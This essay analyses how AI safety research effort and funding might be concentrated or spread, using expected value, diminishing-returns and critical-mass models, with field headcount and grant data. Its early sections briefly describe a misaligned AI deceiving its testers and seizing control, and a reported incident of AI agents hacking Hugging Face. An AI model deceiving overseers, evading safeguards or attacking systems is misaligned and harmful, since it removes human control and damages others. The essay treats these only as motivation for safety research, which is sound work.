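# Concentrating or spreading effort in AI safety research: portfolio and explore–exploit reasoning under deep uncertainty

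## What has to be allocated, and why the choice is hard

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm on a very large scale. At most a few thousand people do it full-time. AI could cause a catastrophe in several quite different ways, and researchers have proposed dozens of lines of work to prevent one. Time and money spent on one line can't be spent on another, so every researcher, organisation and funder has to choose, without being able to check in advance which line will matter.

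People who argue about this choice borrow from economics, statistics, the philosophy of science and decision theory. Most lean towards either concentrating effort on whatever looks most important or spreading it out.

### Threat models and research agendas

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In one, called "misaligned AI" or "loss of control", a company trains a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. The system behaves well in testing, gains access to important computers and eventually takes control from humans. In a second, called misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the user asks for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. In a third, called concentration of power, a small group uses AI to replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and so gains power that nobody can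 take back.

One funder may worry about all of these threats at once. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German grant programme, covers loss of control, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, power concentration, and the slow effects of AI on human development, according to Manifund's running digest of the field's funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). But the threats call for different work. A method that makes an AI system reliably obey its owner helps prevent loss of control, but it doesn't stop an owner from using the system to seize power.

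A research agenda is a connected programme of research that aims to reduce one or more threats. Some examples:

- Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to find out what it is computing, partly in the hope of catching deception that its answers do not reveal.
- Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to judge AI work that is too hard for people to check directly, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.
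- Researchers in AI control suppose that a system is already trying to get round its safeguards, and design monitoring that lets people get useful work out of it anyway.
- Theorists try to work out mathematically what a safe system would have to look like, or why a given safety method should be expected to hold.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of technical work into dozens of agendas and, for many of them, lists the assumptions under which they would be useful. These assumptions often conflict. For example, iterative alignment means nudging a model's output step by step towards what people want. According to the review, its supporters assume that language models do not seem very dangerous, that progress is generally smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive anyone at the first attempt. Control researchers plan for the opposite case. The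 choice between the two agendas therefore depends partly on what one expects advanced AI systems to be like.

### How many people and how much money

The most detailed public headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one), with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's count for 2022 was 400. The author listed the known organisations, 70 of them technical, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, but describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

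The estimate of 1,100 people is probably too low. Several readers thought its counts of technical safety staff at Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) were too small, and the author agreed that the method misses people who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that each new version of the estimate had also raised the numbers for past years, and suggested that the true technical count might be 50 to 100 percent higher. The author attributed part of that rise to a change in the model. At the growth rates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for the rest, the 1,100 would have become roughly 1,400 by September 2026. Applying the upper end of the reader's suggestion to all staff, not just technical staff, gives a ceiling of only 2,800.

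Estimates of the technical field's size also depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research estimate that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, most of them in the teams at AI companies that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. The field is much larger if we count all of them than if we regard most of their work as ordinary product development.

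The best current source on funding is Manifund's table of the main funders, dated 1 November 2026. Its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some dollars appear twice because one funder gives through another. The table covers only outside funders, not AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. A 2017 estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, put total spending at about $9 million.

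Even a single funder's total depends on what is counted. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's figure for the same year is $409 million, because it adds up the public grant lists of two whole funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

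### Money is less scarce than experienced people

On these figures, expected giving more than tripled in a year, while the number of people was growing by about a quarter. This gap would help explain why organisations with money complain about hiring. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that measures what new AI models are capable of, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talent, even with salaries of up to $503,000. The team had 35 people, according to 金融界's Chinese report of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), and Barnes wanted it to be many times larger. Proposals for independent auditing of AI companies face the same shortage. Irwin (2026),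 in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff the auditors, and that training more may take longer than many realise.

Grantmakers are also in short supply. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, says that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that when the foundation hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. The writer Scott Alexander was puzzled that a lack of grantmakers would hold the foundation back. He could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million, and he noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, brings in temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two of looking around.

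The grantmaker gave several reasons. Some organisations want money from other funders so that they don't depend on one. Others could use more money, but less well than competing projects would. Some are in a queue that nobody has had time to work through. The new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. These reasons seem to explain most of the puzzle, though the grantmaker also concedes that a good organisation can be short of money even when the field as a whole has enough.

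A plan that treats people and dollars as interchangeable will go wrong, because a funder can double its budget in a year, but a researcher with ten years' experience takes ten years to train. The money may also not last. More could come from the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Olson (2026) expects to create the world's largest charitable organisations in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. But the field's income would then depend on the fortunes of the companies it worries about. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the main donors are heavily exposed.

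### Expected value and deep uncertainty

The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Imagine a team that could work on threat A or threat B, two catastrophes that would be equally bad. An adviser thinks that A has a 60 percent chance of being real and that the team, if it is, would have a 2 percent chance of averting it. The adviser gives B only a 30 percent chance of being real, but thinks the team would have a 5 percent chance of averting it. The expected number of catastrophes averted is

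- on threat A: 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012
- on threat B: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

and the team should work on B, although A is twice as likely.

A second adviser, just as well informed, agrees about the team but puts the threats at 80 percent and 10 percent. The results become 0.016 for A and 0.005 for B, so this adviser favors A instead of B. The team could average the two advisers' estimates, but the choice would then depend on how much weight each adviser gets, which they are unlikely to agree on. A wins with equal weights, and B wins only if the first adviser gets more than about 79 percent of the weight.

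This is a small case of deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties cannot agree on, or cannot justify, probabilities for the outcomes or a model that links actions to them. The real disagreements are wider than the invented ones. Arb Research collected what the leaders of five large AI companies had said by late 2025. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ran from about 0 to 25 percent, and their dates for when AI would fully automate AI research ran from mid-2027 to as late as 2035.

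It is even harder to estimate how much research would reduce a risk. Many people will offer a probability that a given threat is real, but there is no tested model of how much a year of, say, interpretability research lowers the risk. Real decisions therefore have no reliable equivalent of the 2 percent and 5 percent in the example.

### Why experience does not settle it

In most fields, disagreements like these shrink as results come in. A charity that hands out malaria nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them and change course the next year. In AI safety, the outcome that matters most may happen only once, and by then it would be too late to use the lesson. If no catastrophe comes, nobody could tell from the outcome alone whether the research worked, the threat was never real, or everyone got lucky.

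Researchers do get weaker kinds of feedback. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable pieces, and gave that work lower priority. The results were useful evidence about that tool, but they left open whether some other kind of interpretability will one day catch a dangerous system. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident that Coefficient Giving mentions among the work of one of its grantees. Accidents like this make one kind of threat model more believable, but they don't show which agenda would have stopped a worse accident.

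Experts disagree about whether a research agenda was worth its researchers' time, even after several years of results. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked researchers who had taken risks on ambitious directions that had not worked out, or not yet. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks in detail, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead. Yet he was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its own ambitious and mostly theoretical work. It would be optimistic to expect experts to agree about an agenda that is just starting.

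### The field, the funder and the individual

The question "how should AI safety divide its effort?" can mean at least three things, and people often answer one while thinking of another.

The field's division of labour is the sum of thousands of separate decisions, so nobody decides what the field as a whole should do. But asking what it should do gives a standard to compare its present state with.

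Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026, so its choices directly change the overall allocation. They also change what other people do, since researchers go where there are jobs. Braun complains that job and funding incentives push people away from ambitious problems.

A single researcher or small donor is such a small part of the field that they can take everyone else's choices more or less as given. One person among 1,100 is less than a thousandth of the field, and the Transformative AI Fund, which expects to give $4 million in 2026, supplies about 0.2 percent of the money. To decide what to do, a researcher or donor this small needs to know the marginal return, which is the extra value produced by one more researcher or dollar.

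The three answers can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the best division of 1,000 researchers is 600 on misaligned AI, 300 on misuse and 100 on concentration of power, but the actual numbers are 800, 150 and 50. Most of the field should still work on misaligned AI, but the next researcher, if equally good at all three, should join one of the two smaller groups. A funder with half the field's money could correct much of the imbalance alone. A researcher who divided each week among the three threats in the ideal proportions would probably never become expert in any of them.

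### Two simple answers

"Back the likeliest" is the advice to put most people and money on the most probable threat, or on the agenda that looks best at present. Some who give this advice mean the option with the highest expected value, which may not be the most probable one, as with threats A and B. The reasoning is that people and money do less good on anything other than the best option.

To "spread the bets" is to support work on several threats, and several agendas, at the same time, because today's ranking of them could easily be wrong and a field that has put everything into one agenda has nothing to fall back on if it fails. A large funder can do this with its own budget, but a single researcher mostly can't, and can help spread the field's bets only by choosing a line of work that few others have chosen.

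## How diminishing returns spread effort without any aversion to risk

Even a funder who cares only about expected value can have reason to spread effort across problems. The first researchers on a problem tend to pick the easiest and most useful work. If the hundredth adds much less than the first did, the next researcher may do more good on a less important problem where hardly anyone is working.

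### The rule of equal marginal returns

Suppose a funder has placed researchers on several options. Moving one person from A to B is worthwhile if B gains more than A loses. With diminishing returns, each such move lowers the marginal return on B and raises it on A, so further moves gain less. When no move helps, one extra researcher would add the same amount on every option that has researchers. An option can rightly stay empty if even its first researcher would add less than that.

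The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce applied this reasoning to science in 1879, less than a decade after economists started to think in terms of margins, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013). In a shorter passage, online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce describes a procedure for following the rule. A researcher starts with the study that has the highest return and continues until its return falls to what a second study would yield at the start. The researcher then carries on both, keeping their returns equal, until a third becomes as good, and so on. Peirce thought returns diminish because each addition to knowledge takes more resources than the last and is worth less. His example was chemistry, where William Wollaston had once made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, but a thousand well-equipped chemists could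 no longer match them.

Large funders still reason this way. Equalising marginal returns is one of two frameworks that Coefficient Giving uses to choose between causes (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*).

### A hundred researchers and three options

Take 100 equally able researchers and three options with weights of 60, 30 and 10. An option's weight is the value of a given amount of progress on it. If the options address three equally terrible threats, for instance, the weights could be the percentage chances that each threat is the real one. If x researchers make f(x) progress on any of the options, the funder wants to make

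60·f(x₁) + 30·f(x₂) + 10·f(x₃)

as large as possible, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ adding up to 100.

With linear returns, f(x) = x, and each researcher on the first option adds 60 no matter how many already work on it, so everyone should work on that option. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a real example of such work: paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed.

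With logarithmic returns, f(x) = log x, doubling the number of researchers always adds the same amount of progress. The marginal returns are 60/x₁, 30/x₂ and 10/x₃. They are equal when the numbers of researchers are proportional to the weights, so the best split is 60, 30 and 10.

With square-root returns, it takes four times as many people to make twice the progress. The marginal returns are 60/(2√x₁), 30/(2√x₂) and 10/(2√x₃). They are equal when researchers are divided in proportion to the squares of the weights (3,600, 900 and 100), which gives about 78, 20 and 2 researchers.

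The last calculation works for any power. If returns are x^a, with a between 0 and 1, the marginal return is weight × a × x^(a−1). Setting this equal across the options gives shares proportional to weight^(1/(1−a)). As a approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the share of the option with the largest weight approaches 100%. As a approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1 and the split approaches the one for logarithmic returns. The formula also covers negative powers, which describe problems where the remaining danger shrinks as people are added.

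| Returns to x researchers | Effect of doubling the researchers | Best split of 100 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| x | progress doubles | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| x^0.8 | progress grows 1.74 times | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| √x | progress grows 1.41 times | 78 / 20 / 2 |
| log x | progress grows by a fixed amount | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| danger left is 1/x | danger left halves | 47 / 33 / 19 |

Increasing returns, where each extra person adds more than the last, also put everyone on one option.

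Two arguments lend some support to the power curves. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who revived Peirce's work in the 1970s, proposed that the number of important findings in science grows as the square root of all findings. If all findings grow in proportion to the number of researchers, important ones follow the square-root row of the table. The second argument is about a funder who pays for the best projects first, when a few are far better than the rest. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the projects' cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve with a parameter α, the marginal return falls as spending^(−1/α). The formula above then gives shares proportional to weight^α, so α = 2 is the square-root case.

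The weights are guesses, and the shape of returns also determines how much revising them changes the allocation. Suppose the funder revises them from 60, 30 and 10 to 50, 40 and 10. With linear returns nothing changes, though a slightly bigger revision would move all 100 people. With logarithmic returns ten people move. With square-root returns the split goes from 78, 20 and 2 to about 60, 38 and 2.

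Assuming the wrong returns curve often loses little value. If returns follow the square root of effort, a funder who splits effort 60/30/10 still gets 97 percent of the best possible value, and one who puts everyone on the first option gets 88 percent. Splitting effort when returns are linear loses more, since a 60/30/10 split then yields only 77 percent of what concentrating would.

With a pure logarithm, leaving any option empty would be infinitely bad, however unimportant the option, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A more sensible curve is log(1 + x/k), where k is the number of researchers at which an extra one adds half as much as the first did. If k is 1, the best split is 61, 30 and 9, almost the same as before. If k is 20, it is 73, 27 and 0. If k is 100 or more, everyone should work on the first option, even though returns diminish from the first researcher.

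So diminishing returns spread people out only if there are enough people to crowd the best option. AI safety has few people for its dozens of agendas, and nobody has measured k for any of these agendas.

### Why research might have logarithmic returns

The best-known argument for the logarithm comes from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a 2014 series on how to value research. He considers problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem is solved completely once the total effort on it reaches some unknown threshold, and not at all before then.

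What should someone so ignorant believe? Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude within a plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose a safety problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four orders of magnitude in that range. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then gives a 25 percent chance of success for 90 researcher-years of work. The next 25 percentage points take another 900 researcher-years, and the 25 after that take 9,000.

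Failure also rules out the easy cases. After 100 researcher-years without success, the next researcher-year has about a 0.14 percent chance of solving the problem. After 1,000, the chance is about 0.02 percent. This decline is steep, though a little gentler than it looked in advance.

To extend this from a single problem to a whole field, Cotton-Barratt adds three assumptions: the problems' difficulties range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and no single discovery is far more valuable than all the others. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains about the same number of problems, with about the same total value, but takes ten times as much effort to work through as the one before. Total benefit therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of effort, whether researchers choose the problems with the most benefit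 per unit of effort or simply the easiest ones.

The logarithmic approximation holds less well if researchers work on all the problems in parallel. In a spreadsheet model with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

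In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites evidence from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in an industry's costs as it gains practice), quality of life and the history of research, but none from AI safety. His overview of the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, calls the models for single problems "quite crude".

Two of his assumptions look doubtful for AI safety. He warns that the approximation can fail towards the beginning of a field, and many safety agendas are only a few years old. It also fails when people know that a task has a large minimum cost. In early 2020 nobody thought that going from $1 million to $2 million would do as much for COVID vaccination as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, because vaccinating billions of people was bound to be expensive. A safety method that works only after engineers have built it into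 every frontier model may have a similar minimum cost. The logarithm is a reasonable starting point when one knows almost nothing about a problem, but someone who knows more should use a different curve.

If returns are logarithmic, work on a problem adds less when other people will do much more work on it later. In another piece from 2014, Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord compared a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less, with a slow one that takes years or decades. They argued that a slow takeoff would alarm society and might bring in hundreds of times as much safety work as had gone before. They concluded that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, where others would do less of the work.

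Suppose, for example, that a slow takeoff is nine times as likely as a fast one but would attract 100 times as much total work. With logarithmic returns, the marginal values are 0.9/100 for the slow case and 0.1/1 for the fast one, so work aimed at the fast case is worth about eleven times as much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit this advice to direct technical research. Choices that could make a fast takeoff more or less likely need separate thought.

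### The argument over the finance analogy

In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks published a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. In the third, they argued that an individual researcher can sensibly bet on the approach with the highest expected value, but a whole field can't, because the field fails if its one approach fails. They compared this to investors not putting all their money in one place. As an example from the field's own history, they noted that safety researchers had spent much of their effort on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, while few worked on the safety of deep learning more broadly, which soon looked at least as important.

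Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the analogy was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average, and accept a lower average return in exchange. Safety researchers want to minimise the probability of an existential catastrophe, and probably shouldn't care about variance. He thought the allocation of people depends mainly on whether each extra person in an area adds more or less than the last, and on where each person is most productive. He expected returns to rise at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and then to diminish. He wasn't sure when they start to diminish, because the safety field is tiny compared with machine learning as a whole. He also thought alignment work might help only once it is fully mature, in which case everyone should work on the path most likely to succeed.

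Nanda is right about variance. Suppose that 100 people on agenda A would cut the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, that 100 on agenda B would cut it by 3, and that returns are linear. Splitting 100 people evenly would cut it by only 4.5 points. The catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so a lower chance of it is better however averse to risk someone is. An investor, by contrast, might accept a lower average return for a steadier income. The field therefore needs a reason other than reducing variance to spread out.

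Diminishing returns can be a reason to spread effort even without aversion to risk, and the mathematics is the same as in finance. Ferguson and Gilstein's *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (1985) works out how a bettor should divide a fortune between outcomes when exactly one will win. If the odds are good enough and the bettor's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, the best stakes match the probabilities. In one example, the outcomes have chances of 10, 30 and 60 percent, and the bettor stakes those same percentages of the fortune. A bettor whose satisfaction grows linearly with wealth puts everything on one outcome or doesn't bet at all. The bettor's curve describes an attitude to wealth, whereas a research field's curve describes how much progress people make, which evidence could settle.

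Woodside and Hendrycks also argue that many factors multiply together to determine how safe an AI system is, including technical methods, their cost and the safety culture of the company that builds it. If one factor is zero, the whole product is zero. Peirce had made a similar point, that when two kinds of knowledge are useful only in combination, it is worth continuing to investigate even the less profitable one. Suppose safety is proportional to x₁^0.6 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.1. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the best split of 100 people is again 60, 30 and 10.

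This supports working on technical methods and company culture at the same time. It's a weaker argument for funding rival technical agendas, since any one of them might be enough by itself. When one finding can replace another, *§23. Economy of Research* gives the opposite advice, to investigate each less than if it stood alone.

The two sides disagreed more about why to diversify than about whether to do it. Nanda concluded that he probably agreed with having a diverse portfolio, because of what the field would learn from it.

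### Why a small donor may give to one cause

Landsburg (1997) argued in the Slate article *Giving your all* that people who care about the recipients, and whose gifts are small compared with the charities, should give everything to one charity. This can hold even if the field as a whole should spread its money. He asked readers to imagine planning to give $100 to the aid charity CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If they heard that a stranger had just given $100 to CARE, they wouldn't redirect their own CARE gift to the cancer society. Their own first $100 shouldn't make them switch either, since it does exactly as much for CARE as the stranger's.

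*The one charity theorem* gives a short informal proof that a small donor does best by giving everything to one charity. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so the donor does the most good by giving only to the charity whose line is steepest. Being unsure which charity that is doesn't change the result, because the donor can average over the uncertainty and still have one best guess.

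The logarithmic example shows how much a donor can give to one option before it becomes better to spread the money. Suppose the options with weights 60, 30 and 10 already receive $70 million, $20 million and $10 million. Their marginal returns are 60/70 = 0.86, 30/20 = 1.5 and 10/10 = 1. A donor with $10,000 should give it all to the second option, whose marginal return would hardly change, and so should a donor the size of the Transformative AI Fund, with $4 million. The second option's return falls to that of the third after $10 million, and the donor should then divide further money between those two. After a total of about $16.7 million, all three returns are equal, and the rest should be split 60/30/10. If the field were already at the best split, a small donor would do equally well with any of the three.

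The argument can fail in several ways. In AI safety, it probably fails most often because the recipients are small too. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, was about $8,200 in late 2022, so someone who gives away a tenth of a good salary might pay for a whole project and have money left that would do more good in a second one. Splitting can also make sense when projects need a minimum amount to go ahead. If two projects each need $3,000, a donor with $6,000 can fund both.

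EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds that supporting several charities can make it easier to learn about each, and that donors may become discouraged if their only choice turns out badly. In *On giving to charity*, the journalist Felix Salmon objected that Landsburg assumes the total a person gives is fixed. If someone would give $1,000 to one charity but $700 to each of two, and the second does 60 percent as much good per dollar as the first, giving to both does as much good as giving $1,120 to the first.

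Many small donors who follow the same advice at once can together give too much to one option. If 3,000 people each send $10,000 to the second option, they raise its funding from $20 million to $50 million and push its marginal return down to 0.6, below both of the others. Woodside and Hendrycks worried about the same problem among researchers who reach similar judgments about what matters most. Specialising works for the field as a whole only if people can see what others have chosen and can choose again when an option becomes crowded.

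## Critical mass and the cost of spreading people too thinly

Diminishing returns favour spreading because the first researchers on a problem do the most good. But the first few people on a new agenda may get very little done if the agenda is below critical mass. Critical mass is the number of people below which a line of research produces little, or below which each extra person adds more than the last. If each agenda needs 20 people before it produces anything, a field that puts five people on each of ten agendas gets no results from its 50 researchers. A field too small to reach critical mass on several agendas does better to pick one.

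### Why the first few people may achieve little

Some costs are about the same for a small organisation as for a large one. An organisation needs an accountant, a lawyer and someone to run its computers whether it has five researchers or fifty. If these cost $500,000 a year, they come to $100,000 per researcher with five researchers and $10,000 with fifty. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) lists support staff and expensive equipment among the likely reasons why large research centres might produce more per pound.

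Research software has a similar effect. Suppose a good set of tools for studying the inside of neural networks takes five person-years to write. Five people would spend their whole first year on it, while a hundred could share the work and spend less than three weeks each. The hundred could work for different organisations, because anyone can use the tools once they are public.

Newcomers also need someone to teach them, and if an agenda's only experienced researcher leaves, nobody is left to do it. Colleagues also help find mistakes. Five people form ten pairs and 20 people form 190, so the opportunities for informed criticism grow much faster than the group does.

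Finally, some work may be useless until it is mature, which was one of Neel Nanda's reasons for thinking that everyone might have to work on the same path. Suppose a safety method takes 100 researcher-years to develop, no company can use it until it is finished, and dangerous systems are five years away. Twenty people would finish just in time. If they split evenly between two such methods, both would be only half finished after five years. The minimum team size in this example comes from the deadline, since without it ten people could finish one method in ten years.

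### An example with a threshold of 20 people

Suppose an agenda with x people yields ln(x/20) if x is more than 20, and nothing otherwise. Agendas A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Returns are logarithmic above the threshold, so a funder should still divide people among the chosen agendas in proportion to their weights. It is harder to decide how many agendas to choose.

| Researchers | A only | A and B | A, B and C |
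|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | **0.42** | too few people | too few people |
| 400 | 1.80 | **2.12** | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 2.95 | **3.01** |

With 40 people, everyone should work on A. Dividing them 24, 12 and 4 among A, B and C would leave only A above the threshold and yield 0.11, about a quarter as much as putting everyone on A. With 400 people, the best plan is to put 267 on A and 133 on B. A proportional split across all three would give C 40 people, twice its threshold, but those people would do slightly more good on A and B. A group of 1,000 is large enough for all three.

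B becomes worth starting when the field has 135 people, and it should then get 45 of them. C becomes worth starting at about 516 people and should then get about 52. A funder who gives a new agenda only the minimum of 20 people gets no return, even when the agenda deserves support.

The funder wouldn't find the best plan by moving people one at a time. If all 400 people start on A, moving one person to B slightly reduces what A produces and adds nothing at B. Moving 20 people also lowers the total, which doesn't rise above its starting level until 23 have moved. The marginal return is a good guide when returns diminish, but it can mislead here, so the funder has to compare whole teams.

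These numbers depend on the threshold. If it is 5 people instead of 20, B is worth starting once the field has about 34 people, and C once it has about 129. If it is 50, the field needs about 338 people for B and 1,290 for C. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 technical researchers, which would be enough for all three agendas with a threshold of 20 but only for A and B with a threshold of 50.

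### Evidence from research groups

The best-known attempt to measure critical mass comes from Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*. They used the results of a 2008 exercise in which UK funding bodies had experts grade the research of university groups. In their model, a group's strength is what its N members would achieve alone, plus a contribution from every pair who exchange ideas:

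S = aN + ½bN(N − 1)

In this model, strength per person rises in a straight line as the group grows, until the group is too large for everyone to work with everyone else. It then breaks into subgroups, and the line flattens. The bend came at about 12.5 people for 45 applied mathematics groups, about 25 in physics and about 41 in the medical sciences. Pure mathematics had no visible bend. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) applied the same model to statistics and operational research and put the bend at 18, a size that only five of 29 groups exceeded.

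Kenna and Berche set the critical mass at half the size where the line bends, so about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 in medicine. They derive it by asking where an extra researcher would add most, and groups below it can still produce research. A newcomer to a growing group does their own work and also makes the others more productive. Below critical mass, there are too few others to benefit, and the newcomer would add more to a large group. Between critical mass and the bend, the newcomer adds more than they would in a large group. Kenna and Berche therefore advise funders to favour medium-sized groups over large ones, and advise small groups to grow until they reach critical mass.

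For computer science, the discipline closest to most technical AI safety work, three different bends fitted the data almost equally well, giving critical masses of about 6, 16 and 25. The researchers took this to mean that computer science is really several subjects with different ways of working. That may be right, but the estimates are little help in deciding whether a safety team of ten is big enough.

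Good groups also attract money and staff, so quality may cause size rather than the reverse. Kenna and Berche reply that if this were the main explanation, quality would keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score, instead of levelling off. This is not conclusive, because group sizes also depend on things like student numbers, which could cause the levelling off too. A later paper on the same model, *Academic research groups* (2015), acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts had found no evidence that groups below a critical size do poor work.

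Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, looked at smaller units. They asked leaders of UK biology research groups how many people were in their group, and matched the 398 usable replies with five years of publications. The average group had about seven people, including its leader. A group twice as large as another typically published only about 1.5 times as many papers, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns.

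Output per person fell in larger groups because each group had only one leader, whose large contribution was averaged over more people. A straight line fitted the data well, with about ten papers for a leader alone and about two more for each additional member, and there was no sign that members of larger groups hindered one another. Cook and colleagues concluded that funders should pay for more leaders with small groups, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. They also warned that hiring more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders.

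### Evidence from grants

Most studies of grants find little benefit in making them very large. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to give a lot of money to a few scientists or less money to many. Nineteen of them compared grant size with results such as publications and citations. In 17 of these, larger grants did worse, made no clear difference, or brought diminishing gains beyond some point. The other two found that more money went with more output but didn't check whether the gains diminished.

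The funding level at which gains tail off varies widely. Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, analysed 2,938 grants and found only modest gains above about $300,000 a year per laboratory, and falling output above $750,000. Cook and colleagues object that Berg gave no statistical evidence for the fall. In a study of 1,755 mental health grants, returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. Generous funding brought especially poor returns in South Africa, where each extra paper from holders of research chairs cost 22 times as much as one from comparable researchers without a chair.

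Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, though they suspect that reaching critical mass often doesn't require very much funding. Most of their evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine, and it measures success by counting papers and citations, which can miss the value of unusual work.

In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) tried to measure new ideas more directly. They took 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, and counted how often the recipients' papers carried "emerging keywords", the subject terms whose use was growing fastest in the medical literature at the time. Larger grants produced more of these keywords per researcher, but grants of less than 5 million yen (a few tens of thousands of dollars) produced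 the most per yen.

This comparison probably makes small grants look more productive than they are. Ohniwa and colleagues divided everything the lead researchers published in the six years after a grant began by the size of the grant. The grants don't pay the lead researcher's salary, so a researcher who would have published much the same papers without the grant makes a small one look very effective. The count also leaves out papers by other project members, which Ohniwa and colleagues say may be unfair to large grants.

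### Groups, grants and fields are different things

None of these studies tests the example of the 20-person threshold, because that example is about the size of a field, not of a group or grant. A field includes everyone who works on a subject, whether or not they work together. A hundred people on one agenda could form five groups of 20 or 20 groups of five. Evidence that groups of five do well would favour the second arrangement, but a funder couldn't use it to decide whether the agenda should have 100 people or 30.

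Small groups can also get many of the advantages of size from the institution or field around them. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found 42 papers that each reached a single overall conclusion about scale in biomedical and related research. Fifteen found that larger operations produced more for their cost, nine found the opposite and seven found no difference. For research teams, three papers reported each of these results. For whole universities and institutes, nine papers found that larger ones did better and three found the opposite. We would roughly expect this pattern if costly equipment and support staff matter more than having a big team.

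Studies of the number of authors per paper may help someone to staff a project, but they don't show how many projects an agenda needs. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) found that the impact of 1.5 million publications responding to crises rose with the logarithm of the number of authors, at a rate that varied from crisis to crisis. *Synergy, not size* (2025) found a best team size only in some disciplines, including physics, philosophy and sociology.

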